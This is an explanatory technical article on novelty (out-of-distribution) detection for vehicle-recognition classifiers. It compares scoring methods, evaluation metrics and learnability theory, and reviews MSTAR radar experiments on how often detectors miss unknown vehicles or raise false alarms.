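E compresses the input and D rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on four vehicle types should rebuild a cow badly. It may rebuild the ambulance well, because the ambulance has wheels or tracks, a hull and hatches like the training vehicles. A very plain image may also have a small reconstruction error because it has little detail to rebuild.

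A generative model estimates how probable each possible image is, so it offers a direct score, the negative log-likelihood of the input:

$$s_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log p(x)$$

Li and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models gave novel images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, even though low likelihood looks like the natural definition of "unlike the training data". Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of their comparison because they considered them generally less competitive and saw no evidence that they work at ImageNet scale.

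### Outlier exposure

All the scores so far can work with a classifier whose training included only known classes. Outlier exposure changes the training. Engineers add images of other things and train the network to give them equal probabilities for all known classes. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x_{\text{out}}) \right)$$

where x is a familiar image with label y, x<sub>out</sub> is an outlier image and λ sets the weight of the new term. If the outlier is a bus that produces the ambulance's logits, the term in brackets is 2.95. Its minimum, which the network reaches by giving every class 0.25, is 1.39. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.25 for every class on buses, and its softmax confidence becomes a better novelty score.

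Liu and colleagues trained the energy directly, pushing it below one limit for familiar images and above another for outliers, which came from a large collection of small web photographs. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the detector wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of novel images after ordinary outlier exposure and 3.3 percent after energy training. Without outliers in training, the better detector wrongly accepted 33 percent.

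These gains depend on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at its optimum, training the energy version is equivalent to training a two-way classifier to separate the familiar images from the chosen outliers. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit the proof. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3 percent for near novelty, against about 81 percent for the best scores without outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the near test sets. For far novelty, outlier exposure reached 81.4 percent, lower than several methods that used no outliers.

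Collecting outliers for military sensors is expensive. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids new collection by applying simple transformations to the training images and treating the results as lying between familiar and novel data. But a transformed image of a personnel carrier is unlikely to show the features that distinguish an ambulance.

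### From a score to a flag

The detector flags an input if its score s(x) is at least the threshold λ (a different λ from the weight above). Engineers can choose λ without any novel examples. They compute the scores of, say, 1,000 familiar vehicles kept out of training, and set λ so that only the 50 highest scores reach it. About 5 percent of familiar vehicles will then trigger a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. Conformal prediction makes this kind of threshold precise.

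Such a threshold does not show how many novel objects the detector will find. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular rule that sets the threshold at the lowest confidence the classifier gave to any known-class example. If that example is the half-hidden truck at 0.40, the detector accepts an ambulance at 0.93 as a known class.

Engineers also need to check whether a high or a low score indicates novelty. Zhao and colleagues add random noise to a network's parameters and measure how much its output changes. In their test, outputs varied more for known classes than for unknown ones, so they flag inputs with little variation as novel. Ensemble methods instead treat disagreement among their members as a sign of novelty. The difference in variation shrank when unknown classes resembled known ones.

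A tester needs both familiar and novel examples to measure detection. Suppose a trial has 1,000 familiar vehicles and 100 novel ones, and a detector gives each a score from 1 to 5. Lowering the threshold for flagging a vehicle as novel flags more vehicles in both groups.

| Flag if the score is at least | Novel vehicles flagged (detection rate) | Familiar vehicles flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
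| 5 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 95.7 percent here, counting a tie between a novel and a familiar vehicle as half. This would be considered a strong result in many papers.

The same detector has a false alarm rate of 30 percent at 95 percent detection. This is the share of familiar vehicles it flags at a threshold of 2, the highest threshold that finds at least 95 percent of the novel ones. Novel vehicles may be rarer in the field than in the trial. Among 1,000 vehicles of which ten are novel, the detector would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag 297, so only about one flag in 31 would be a novel vehicle. With a threshold of 4, it would raise about 40 false alarms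 and miss two of the ten novel vehicles. The AUROC does not show this tradeoff because it averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use.

Papers call the 95 percent figure FPR95, but they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues fix the detection rate for novel inputs at 95 percent and measure the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues fix the acceptance rate for familiar inputs at 95 percent and measure the share of novel inputs that the detector misses. An operator who reads "FPR95 of 10 percent" needs to know whether the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of familiar inputs or misses 10 percent of novel ones, such as ambulances.

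### How the methods rank

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods under the same rules on CIFAR and ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent. ASH removes a large part of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
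| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours do best on CIFAR-10 among the methods that don't use outliers, but on ImageNet they are worse than plain softmax confidence at finding near novelty. The kind of network also matters, since ASH did much worse on transformers and relative Mahalanobis did much better.

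Later papers report similar reversals. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) did worse on average than nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 but better than every method it was compared with on CIFAR-100. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenMax had an average AUROC of 89 percent on CIFAR-10, yet its FPR95 was 23 percent for handwritten digits and 48 percent for photographs from CIFAR-100.

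Small differences in the table are a poor guide to which score to choose for a new sensor. Li and colleagues observe that simple scores such as maximum softmax probability remain highly competitive. On a small computer, running time may decide the choice. Zhang and colleagues found that the softmax and logit scores added almost no time, while ASH and nearest neighbours could take orders of magnitude longer.

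Published gains can also come from the way developers tune a detector. Lee and Kang fitted detectors using novel images, then tested them on other images from the same novel dataset, as is common practice. When they left that whole dataset out of the fitting, the average AUROC of a linear fit on the network's features fell from 98.9 to 91.7 percent on ImageNet and from 94.5 to 74.7 percent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result was well below the 80.8 percent of VarRatio, which uses no novel images. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising the particular dataset. Similarly, a detector fitted on buses and tractors could learn to recognise those vehicles rather than novel objects in general. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way.

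In most of these benchmarks, the familiar images come from familiar conditions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which the familiar group included distorted and restyled images, which a good detector should accept. For most methods, the AUROC for near novelty on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points, and for maximum softmax probability it fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent. Many detectors flagged known objects because conditions had changed, as they might flag a truck in fog. Training on more varied versions of the familiar images helped, but the best combination still reached only 69.7 percent.

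## Why novelty detection can fail in principle, and the replies

Nearly all the scores in the last section use a network trained only to tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula cannot fix this limitation, because the network may already have discarded the information a detector needs.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the premise that training does little to produce features that do not help separate the known classes, as the red cross on the ambulance illustrated.

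A new object may differ from the known classes only in features that don't help tell those classes apart. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a classifier of cars and trucks confidently labels a dog a truck because something in the dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars. They argue that training on cars and trucks does not require a network to learn how dogs differ from trucks.

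Scores computed from the network cannot restore what its features leave out. If z(x) stands for the features of input x, each such score is some function g of them:

$$s(x) = g(z(x)), \qquad \text{so} \quad z(x_1) = z(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s(x_1) = s(x_2)$$

Novelty detection can fail whether it uses feature distances or scores such as softmax confidence and energy, because the last layer computes the logits from the features. A new object can have features typical of the training data and one logit well above the rest, so neither kind of test flags it as new.

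Whether the network can detect the ambulance as novel depends on which features it has learned. Suppose it has learned to look for a turret, launch tubes and a cargo bed. It would then treat any vehicle with none of them as a personnel carrier, including the ambulance. But if the conversion raised the roof, and the network uses hull height to separate carriers from trucks, the ambulance's features may fall between the two classes, where a distance score could flag it. The argument therefore shows that detection can fail, and the engineers cannot tell from accuracy on the four known classes whether it will fail for their network.

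### How far the experiments bear it out

Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95 percent of new images from those categories correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

This is an extreme case, with three very different classes and a new one that closely resembles one of them. A network with more classes has to learn finer distinctions. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the nearest-neighbour score reached 90.6 percent on near novelty for a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories. A classifier of four vehicle types has few classes, like the dog experiment, but they resemble each other more, so it has to learn more detail.

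Li and colleagues tested how much error any score could avoid, using four networks trained on ImageNet. Their "oracle" was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images, though a real detector never has novel images to train on. The oracle still could not clearly separate the familiar images from the harder novel ones, and Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible. A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch, so their figure is better read as an estimate than as a strict limit.

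Much of the other error came from features irrelevant to the difference. Suppose the ambulance lies four standard deviations from the average carrier on one feature and is ordinary on 511 others, all independent. A distance score using only the first feature would have an AUROC above 99 percent. Over all 512, carriers' squared distances average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the ambulance's averages 528, so the AUROC drops to about 64 percent.

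When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best exposed a given novel dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But these combinations did not transfer to other novel datasets. For one network, the 32 that worked best on one dataset made detection worse on two others.

Uncertainty scores failed on both familiar and novel images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so the network is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. The scores separated these from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, produced the same range of uncertainty as familiar images, and detection was close to chance. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the uncertainty scores also accepted over 60 percent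 of novel ones on average across 14 networks. Adding a distance score to an uncertainty score helped on some datasets but not others.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect novelty. With unlimited training data, the range of plausible parameters shrinks until epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though new kinds of object still exist. In their test with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as they added familiar data. The objection is weaker against a Gaussian process, which can stay uncertain in regions without data no matter how many examples it has elsewhere.

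### What learning theory rules out

Li and colleagues criticise existing methods. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could be guaranteed to work. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS.

In their setting, the learner sees labelled examples of known classes only. In use, an unknown share α of the inputs is novel. If R<sub>in</sub>(h) is the average penalty for a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs and R<sub>out</sub>(h) the penalty for accepting novel ones, the total for a classifier h is

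$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable for a given collection of pairings of familiar and novel data if a single method's total error approaches the lowest possible for every pairing as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the collection contains every possible pairing, because novel and familiar inputs overlap in some of them.

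Suppose a fifth of carriers and a fifth of ambulances face the sensor head-on, and the two look identical from that angle. An operator could flag every head-on view.

| Vehicles in the field | Ambulances caught | Carriers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ambulances, 990 carriers | 2 | 198 |
| 900 ambulances, 100 carriers | 180 | 20 |

If both mistakes matter equally, flagging head-on views is a bad rule in the first field and a good one in the second. The training set contains only carriers in both cases, so no method can learn from it which rule to use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, proves similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of novel inputs.

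Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that novelty detection can fail even if no image could come from both a known and an unknown class, and even if the method may collect as much data as each case requires. In a simplified version of the problem, familiar inputs take a huge number of values between 0 and 1, and the novel input is always one particular value outside that set. A finite sample leaves most values unseen, and any of them could be the novel one. A method that accepts only values it has already seen rejects most familiar inputs, while one that accepts everything misses every novel input.

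Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can keep its expected error below α(1−α) in all such cases. If 10 percent of inputs are novel, this bound is 9 percent, hardly better than the 10 percent error of a detector that never flags anything. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a suitably limited set of possible detectors would make the problem learnable.

### Restrictions that make detection possible

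Guarantees are possible again once something is known about how familiar and novel data differ. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results, all for cases where familiar and novel inputs never overlap.

| Further assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A gap of at least a known distance separates them | Yes |
| The density of one of the two changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |
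| The familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, and the familiar data have a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the necessary amount of data beforehand |

For the gap and for smooth densities, engineers can also decide in advance how much data they need if they know a limit on the size of the familiar region.

When a gap separates familiar from novel inputs, a detector can draw a ball around each training example, with the gap as its radius, and accept an input only if it falls inside a ball. No novel input can be that close to a familiar one, so the method never accepts a novel object, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region. This method is close to the nearest-neighbour score, which Fang and colleagues also find reliable for far novelty under similar conditions.

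However, covering the region may take far too much data. If the region is ten steps wide along each feature and every combination of steps needs an example, two features require 100 examples and ten features require 10 billion.

Detecting far novelty therefore has theoretical support, but the ambulance is near novelty. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-novelty detection an open question, and Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness condition is a partial answer. An engineer with images of carriers cannot check how smoothly the images of unknown vehicles vary, or how wide the gap is between the two sets of images. Even a clear gap between the images may disappear in the classifier's features.

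These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have convenient properties and the methods are applied to average cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Confidence can rise far from the data

Scores computed from the logits can fail badly on far novelty, which should be the easy case. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built with ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate along any straight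 line.

Scaling up an input moves it away from the origin along a straight line, which eventually stays within one of the network's linear regions. From there, each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit moves further ahead of the others and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network.

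Suppose the ambulance's input already lies in such an outer region, and that multiplying it by c gives logits of 1 + c for tank, 2 + 3c for carrier, 0.25 + 0.25c for truck and 0.5 + 0.5c for launcher.

| Scale c | Largest logit | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.99998 | 0.995 |

Temperature scaling only delays the rise. The maximum logit and energy scores do no better here, because they would rank the input at scale 5 as the most familiar of the four.

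Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, whereas image pixels have a fixed range. It therefore does not prove that a camera-based classifier will be overconfident on strange images. For radar, the theorem's relevance depends on whether engineers first rescale the echoes to a fixed range.

Some designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which bases its logits on closeness to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from its data. For ordinary networks, they propose training on noise images and penalizing confidence on them, including on the worst-case noise near each image. This greatly lowered confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. However, the method is aimed at noise rather than at novel objects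 such as an ambulance.

### Why a generative model can prefer foreign images

Generative models do not depend on features that separate classes, so they seem to escape Li and colleagues' argument. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested likelihood as a sign of novelty by training the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and then giving it images of house numbers. The paper measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a more probable image.

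| Images shown to the model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, not used in training | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

The model rated the house numbers as more probable than the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles it had trained on. Summed over the 3,072 numbers in an image, their average advantage over unseen CIFAR-10 images was about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the likelihood. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

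Image complexity seems to explain much of this. House numbers are smoother than photographs of animals. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that likelihood closely follows how well a simple program can compress an image, and that images of a single constant colour score highest. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that independently trained models of different kinds still rank images from simple to complex. If the same holds for target images, a vehicle under a plain tarpaulin could score as more familiar than any tank in the training set.

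High density is also different from high probability. If 3,072 numbers each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where every number is zero. But a random draw almost always lies about 55 units from that point, because many small deviations add up. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) applies this idea to novel images, which can lie in a region where the density is high but the volume is so small that the model would almost never generate an image there.

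Li and colleagues argue that likelihood is a flawed novelty score even when the model is perfect. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a curve of the same width around 2. Flagging inputs that are unlikely under a perfect model of the familiar data means flagging those far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent. Flagging only large positive values gives 92.1 percent, because an input of −2 is rare but far more likely to be familiar than novel. The right score is the ratio of the input's probability under the novel data to its probability under the familiar data, and a model of the familiar data gives only the second.

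Several corrections help. The geometric paper accepts an input only if its density is high and its region is thick enough, and reports matching or beating other methods that use the same models. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) reduces the problem by treating complexity as a separate variable. But *Resultant* (2024) describes the underlying causes as unresolved and notes that complexity cannot explain failures where familiar and novel images are equally complex.

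### The replies, and how much they recover

Supporters of novelty detection can accept all of this and still give the classifier information it originally lacked. Outlier exposure does this by including outliers in training. In Li and colleagues' own test, it improved detection for most sets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the training outliers. It also cut accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10 percent, so a target classifier trained this way could mislabel more trucks in fog.

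Another option is to train an "other" class on the novelties that engineers expect. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This would work better with a restricted list of expected novelties. An army can collect images of ambulances, buses and recovery vehicles, for example. Recognising the converted ambulance then becomes an ordinary classification problem, and the remaining risk comes from objects that nobody thought to list.

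One reply to the first step of the argument is to use a large pretrained encoder, since a network trained on millions of varied images learns features that classifying four vehicle types would never require. Li and colleagues found that size and pretraining improved detection, but slowly. Even with the largest encoder they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had more than 5 percent error on the hardest novel images, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle. Such an encoder might register a red cross in a colour photograph, but it cannot do so in a radar image if the paint does not affect the echo.

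An additional sensor can supply the missing information. Hein and colleagues mention redundant sensors or a check by a person as the right response when a classifier is unsure. But a confident mistake wouldn't trigger either, so the second sensor has to observe every object. If radar and infrared each mistake a fifth of ambulances for carriers, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4 percent. If both are wrong about the same ambulances, such as those seen head-on, the figure stays at a fifth.

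### When an opponent chooses the novelty

AUROC treats new inputs as random draws, but in war an opponent chooses much of what the sensor records. Camouflage disguises known vehicles, and decoys imitate them.

Suppose a detector catches every example of nine new types of object and half the examples of a tenth. Its average detection rate across the ten types is 95 percent, but the rate falls to 50 percent if the opponent uses only the tenth. The opponent can arrive at that type without understanding the detector, by dropping disguises that fail in the field and keeping those that work.

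Average cases may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks despite the impossibility results, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest, but an adversary has good reason to look for the worst case. A test that reports only an average over new types can overstate protection. The result for the worst type is more informative, though it covers only the types the testers included.

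## What tests on military sensor data have found

A detector's average performance on new types can hide the one type it misses. Radar tests show how much the average can hide, because most of them use the same small collection of vehicles, which researchers have divided into known and unknown types in different ways.

### The MSTAR vehicles

The standard set in the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) collection has ten vehicle types: the T62 and T72 tanks, the BTR60 and BTR70 wheeled personnel carriers, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

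In the usual test, a classifier trains on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. A harder version tests at 30 degrees. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) uses both versions. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) lists 3,671 training images and 3,502 test images, but reports the angles the other way round, with training at 14 to 16 degrees and testing at 17.

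The training and test images in MSTAR are very similar. Their viewing angles differ by a few degrees at most, and the standard set contains only one physical vehicle for most of the ten target types. This helps explain why networks reach nearly perfect accuracy on MSTAR. Lee and Kim warn that such results do not carry over to real operations, where the available data are scarcer, lower in quality and incomplete.

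Researchers imitate an unknown vehicle by training on some of the ten types and presenting the others as new. None of the types is an ambulance, but training on the BTR60 and presenting the BTR70 as new comes close to the case of the converted ambulance, because the two vehicles share a general shape.

### Held-out vehicles, handwritten digits and noise

An army may have only a handful of labelled images of each vehicle. To address this problem, Inkawhich, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, first collected about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from eight public sources. About 90 percent of them show ships, and none shows an MSTAR vehicle. He made two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or adding noise. He then trained a network, without labels, to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

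He then froze that network and trained a small classifier on its features, using between one and 25 labelled images per vehicle type. With 25 images of each of the ten types, the classifier labelled 90.6 percent of test images correctly. The better of two networks trained from scratch on the same labelled images was correct on 84.5 percent.

Inkawhich also trained a version with outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when given an outlier. He used the 100,000 mostly ship images as the outliers, so he didn't need to collect more data. Accuracy hardly changed, at 89.3 percent.

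Each run of the novelty test used seven of the ten vehicle types, chosen at random, as known classes and the other three as new vehicles. Inkawhich also used random noise, handwritten digits, and simulated radar images made to match MSTAR's collection conditions as novel inputs. Images with lower softmax confidence, at a temperature of 100, received higher novelty scores. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over 250 runs.

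| New inputs | Ordinary training, 1 image per type | Ordinary training, 25 images | Outlier exposure, 1 image per type | Outlier exposure, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 54.1 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| Simulated, road background | 59.6 | 68.3 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| Simulated, medium background | 55.5 | 61.2 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| Simulated, grass background | 44.8 | 52.5 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
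| Random noise | 42.1 | 21.3 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.1 | 22.2 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

With ordinary training, the detector did worse than guessing on the two inputs a person would find easiest to reject. An AUROC of 21.3 percent means that it rated a random noise image as more familiar than a random real vehicle about 79 percent of the time. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises on inputs far from the training data, which may be part of the cause, but nobody has checked that here. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the same score correctly ranked held-out vehicles as less familiar than known ones.

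Outlier exposure almost completely fixed the classifier's handling of noise, but it raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles by only 2.3 points with 25 images per type. Ships and noise both differ greatly from armoured vehicles, so training the classifier to be less confident on ships also makes it less confident on noise. This training teaches it little about how one armoured vehicle differs from another. Adding labelled images of the known vehicles helped far more, raising the AUROC for held-out vehicles from 56.0 to 84.0 percent.

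A detector with an AUROC of 84 percent can still miss most new vehicles and raise many false alarms. If the novelty scores of familiar and new vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores need not do, the centres of the curves lie 1.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar vehicles then catches about 41 percent of new ones. Among 1,000 vehicles of which ten are new, the operator would get about 50 false alarms and four correct warnings.

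### Handling new conditions or flagging new objects

Inkawhich then asked whether one classifier could be accurate in standard conditions, accurate at a new viewing angle, and reliable at flagging new vehicles. At 30 degrees, accuracy was 82.0 percent for four vehicle types with 25 training images per type. At 15 degrees, it was 94.0 percent for five types, even though more types are harder to tell apart.

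One researcher plotted a classifier's confidence on three groups of images: familiar vehicles at 15 degrees, the same kinds of vehicle at 30 degrees, and held-out vehicles at 15 degrees. Confidence separated the first group fairly well from the held-out vehicles. But the classifier gave low confidence to both the held-out vehicles and the familiar vehicles at 30 degrees, so confidence alone could not distinguish an unknown vehicle from a known one seen at an unusual angle.

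In the extreme case of the bell-curve example, familiar vehicles at 30 degrees score exactly like new vehicles at 15 degrees, so any threshold would flag both at the same rate.

| Threshold chosen to accept 80 percent of | Familiar at 15 degrees, wrongly flagged | Familiar at 30 degrees, wrongly flagged | New vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar vehicles at 15 degrees | 20% | 71% | 71% |
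| Familiar vehicles at 30 degrees | 1% | 20% | 20% |

A crew that keeps the threshold from the standard test gets warnings on most of the tanks it sees from a steeper angle. If it raises the threshold to stop those warnings, it misses four out of five new vehicles. Inkawhich concludes that with this design "we cannot have it all" and expects the trade-off to be worse when labelled images are scarcer. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in photographs, where most detectors got much worse once the familiar group included distorted and restyled images.

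The experiment did not include new vehicles at 30 degrees, although an operator would often meet a new vehicle and a new viewing angle together. A radar's own position data give its viewing angle, so a system can warn that the angle is outside the tested range without using the classifier, which is simpler than improving the novelty score. This warning would not identify a new vehicle, but it would tell the operator why novelty warnings had increased.

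A classifier can report high confidence even when it sees targets from an unfamiliar angle. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had learned to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. Testers then used it to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, Simpson called the system "confidently wrong" and said it was about 25 percent accurate but reported 90 percent confidence.

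Simpson's account is a general's rough recollection of one experiment, and it is much weaker evidence than Inkawhich's measurements. Inkawhich's classifier reported lower confidence at the new angle, which produces false alarms, whereas Simpson's system still reported high confidence, so a novelty score that relies on low confidence would not have flagged its errors.

### When known and unknown vehicles change places

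Inkawhich's figure of 84 percent averages over many random choices of known classes. Lee and Kim, of Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, tested particular choices by training a standard radar network on five MSTAR types and treating the other five as unknown. When the known classes were the howitzer, the BMP2, the scout car and the two personnel carriers, softmax confidence separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well. When they swapped the two groups, the boundary between known and unknown vehicles became much less distinct.

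They then tested several scores that use the network's features, dividing the ten types in five different ways and using a quarter of the training images. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Known classes | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 74.2 |
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 44.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| 2S1, BRDM2, BTR60, T62, T72 | 71.6 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
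| All except 2S1, BMP2 and BTR70 | 46.3 | 91.1 | 61.5 |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 88.2 |

The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 91 percent in the first row and does worse than guessing in the second, although both rows use the same sensor, network design and ten vehicles. A developer who tested only the first division would have missed this failure.

On the second division, Lee and Kim tried five kinds of score, most in several versions, and the best reached only 65.6 percent. Such different formulas would be unlikely to all do this poorly if the features still clearly separated the two groups. The result fits Li and colleagues' argument that training to separate the known classes can discard information a detector needs, though Lee and Kim did not test whether a detector with access to the unknown vehicles could have done better.

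The fourth division is the closest to the ambulance, since the BTR60 is known and the BTR70 is not. Nearest neighbours did well on it, scoring 91.1 percent. But only 195 of the 1,355 test images of new vehicles show the BTR70, so a detector that guessed at random on BTR70s and scored 98 percent on the howitzer and the BMP2 would have the same average.

### Subtracting a familiar vehicle

Lee and Kim proposed to score differences between feature vectors instead of the vectors themselves. The program takes the features of the new image and subtracts those of a stored training image from a known class. Suppose it has first rescaled each vector to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the two vectors, the variance of the difference r is

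$$\text{Var}(r) = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$$

This is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for unrelated ones and 4 for exact opposites. Two images of the same kind of howitzer might have a correlation of 0.9, which gives 0.2. In one of Lee and Kim's examples, a test image of the howitzer had a variance below 1 against stored howitzer images and above 1 against each of the other four known types. A vehicle of an unknown type should differ strongly from all five, so the detector flags an image only if its score falls outside the normal range of every known class.

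This change raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC in every division except the first, where it fell from 91.0 to 86.9 percent. AUROC rose from 44.9 to 63.1 percent in the second division and from 46.3 to 87.1 percent in the fourth. The change made the nearest-neighbour score worse in all five divisions. The new method's AUROC figures depend on a scaling constant, which Lee and Kim set to 120, and they note that another value could change the results significantly.

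They expect the subtraction to help partly because it cancels ground clutter that the two images share. The images share clutter when the radar imaged the new vehicle on ground like that in the training images, as in MSTAR. If the new vehicle were in a ruined village and the stored image came from a test range, the difference would contain clutter from both.

### Thresholds from the training data

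A working detector also needs a threshold. Lee and Kim set theirs without any unknown vehicles, counting an image as new if its distance is larger than any distance among the training images. They repeated the test with five amounts of training data and with the howitzer, BMP2, scout car and personnel carriers as known classes. The table shows the Mahalanobis score on the original features.

| Share of training images | AUROC | Known vehicles handled correctly | Unknown vehicles flagged |
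|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9% | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 98.4% | 25.6% |
| 25% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 84.9% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.7% | 100% |

With all the training data, the detector had its best AUROC but missed more than nine in ten unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the data, it flagged nearly everything as unknown, including almost all the known vehicles. Only one of the five settings would have been useful to an operator, and nothing in the training data indicates which one.

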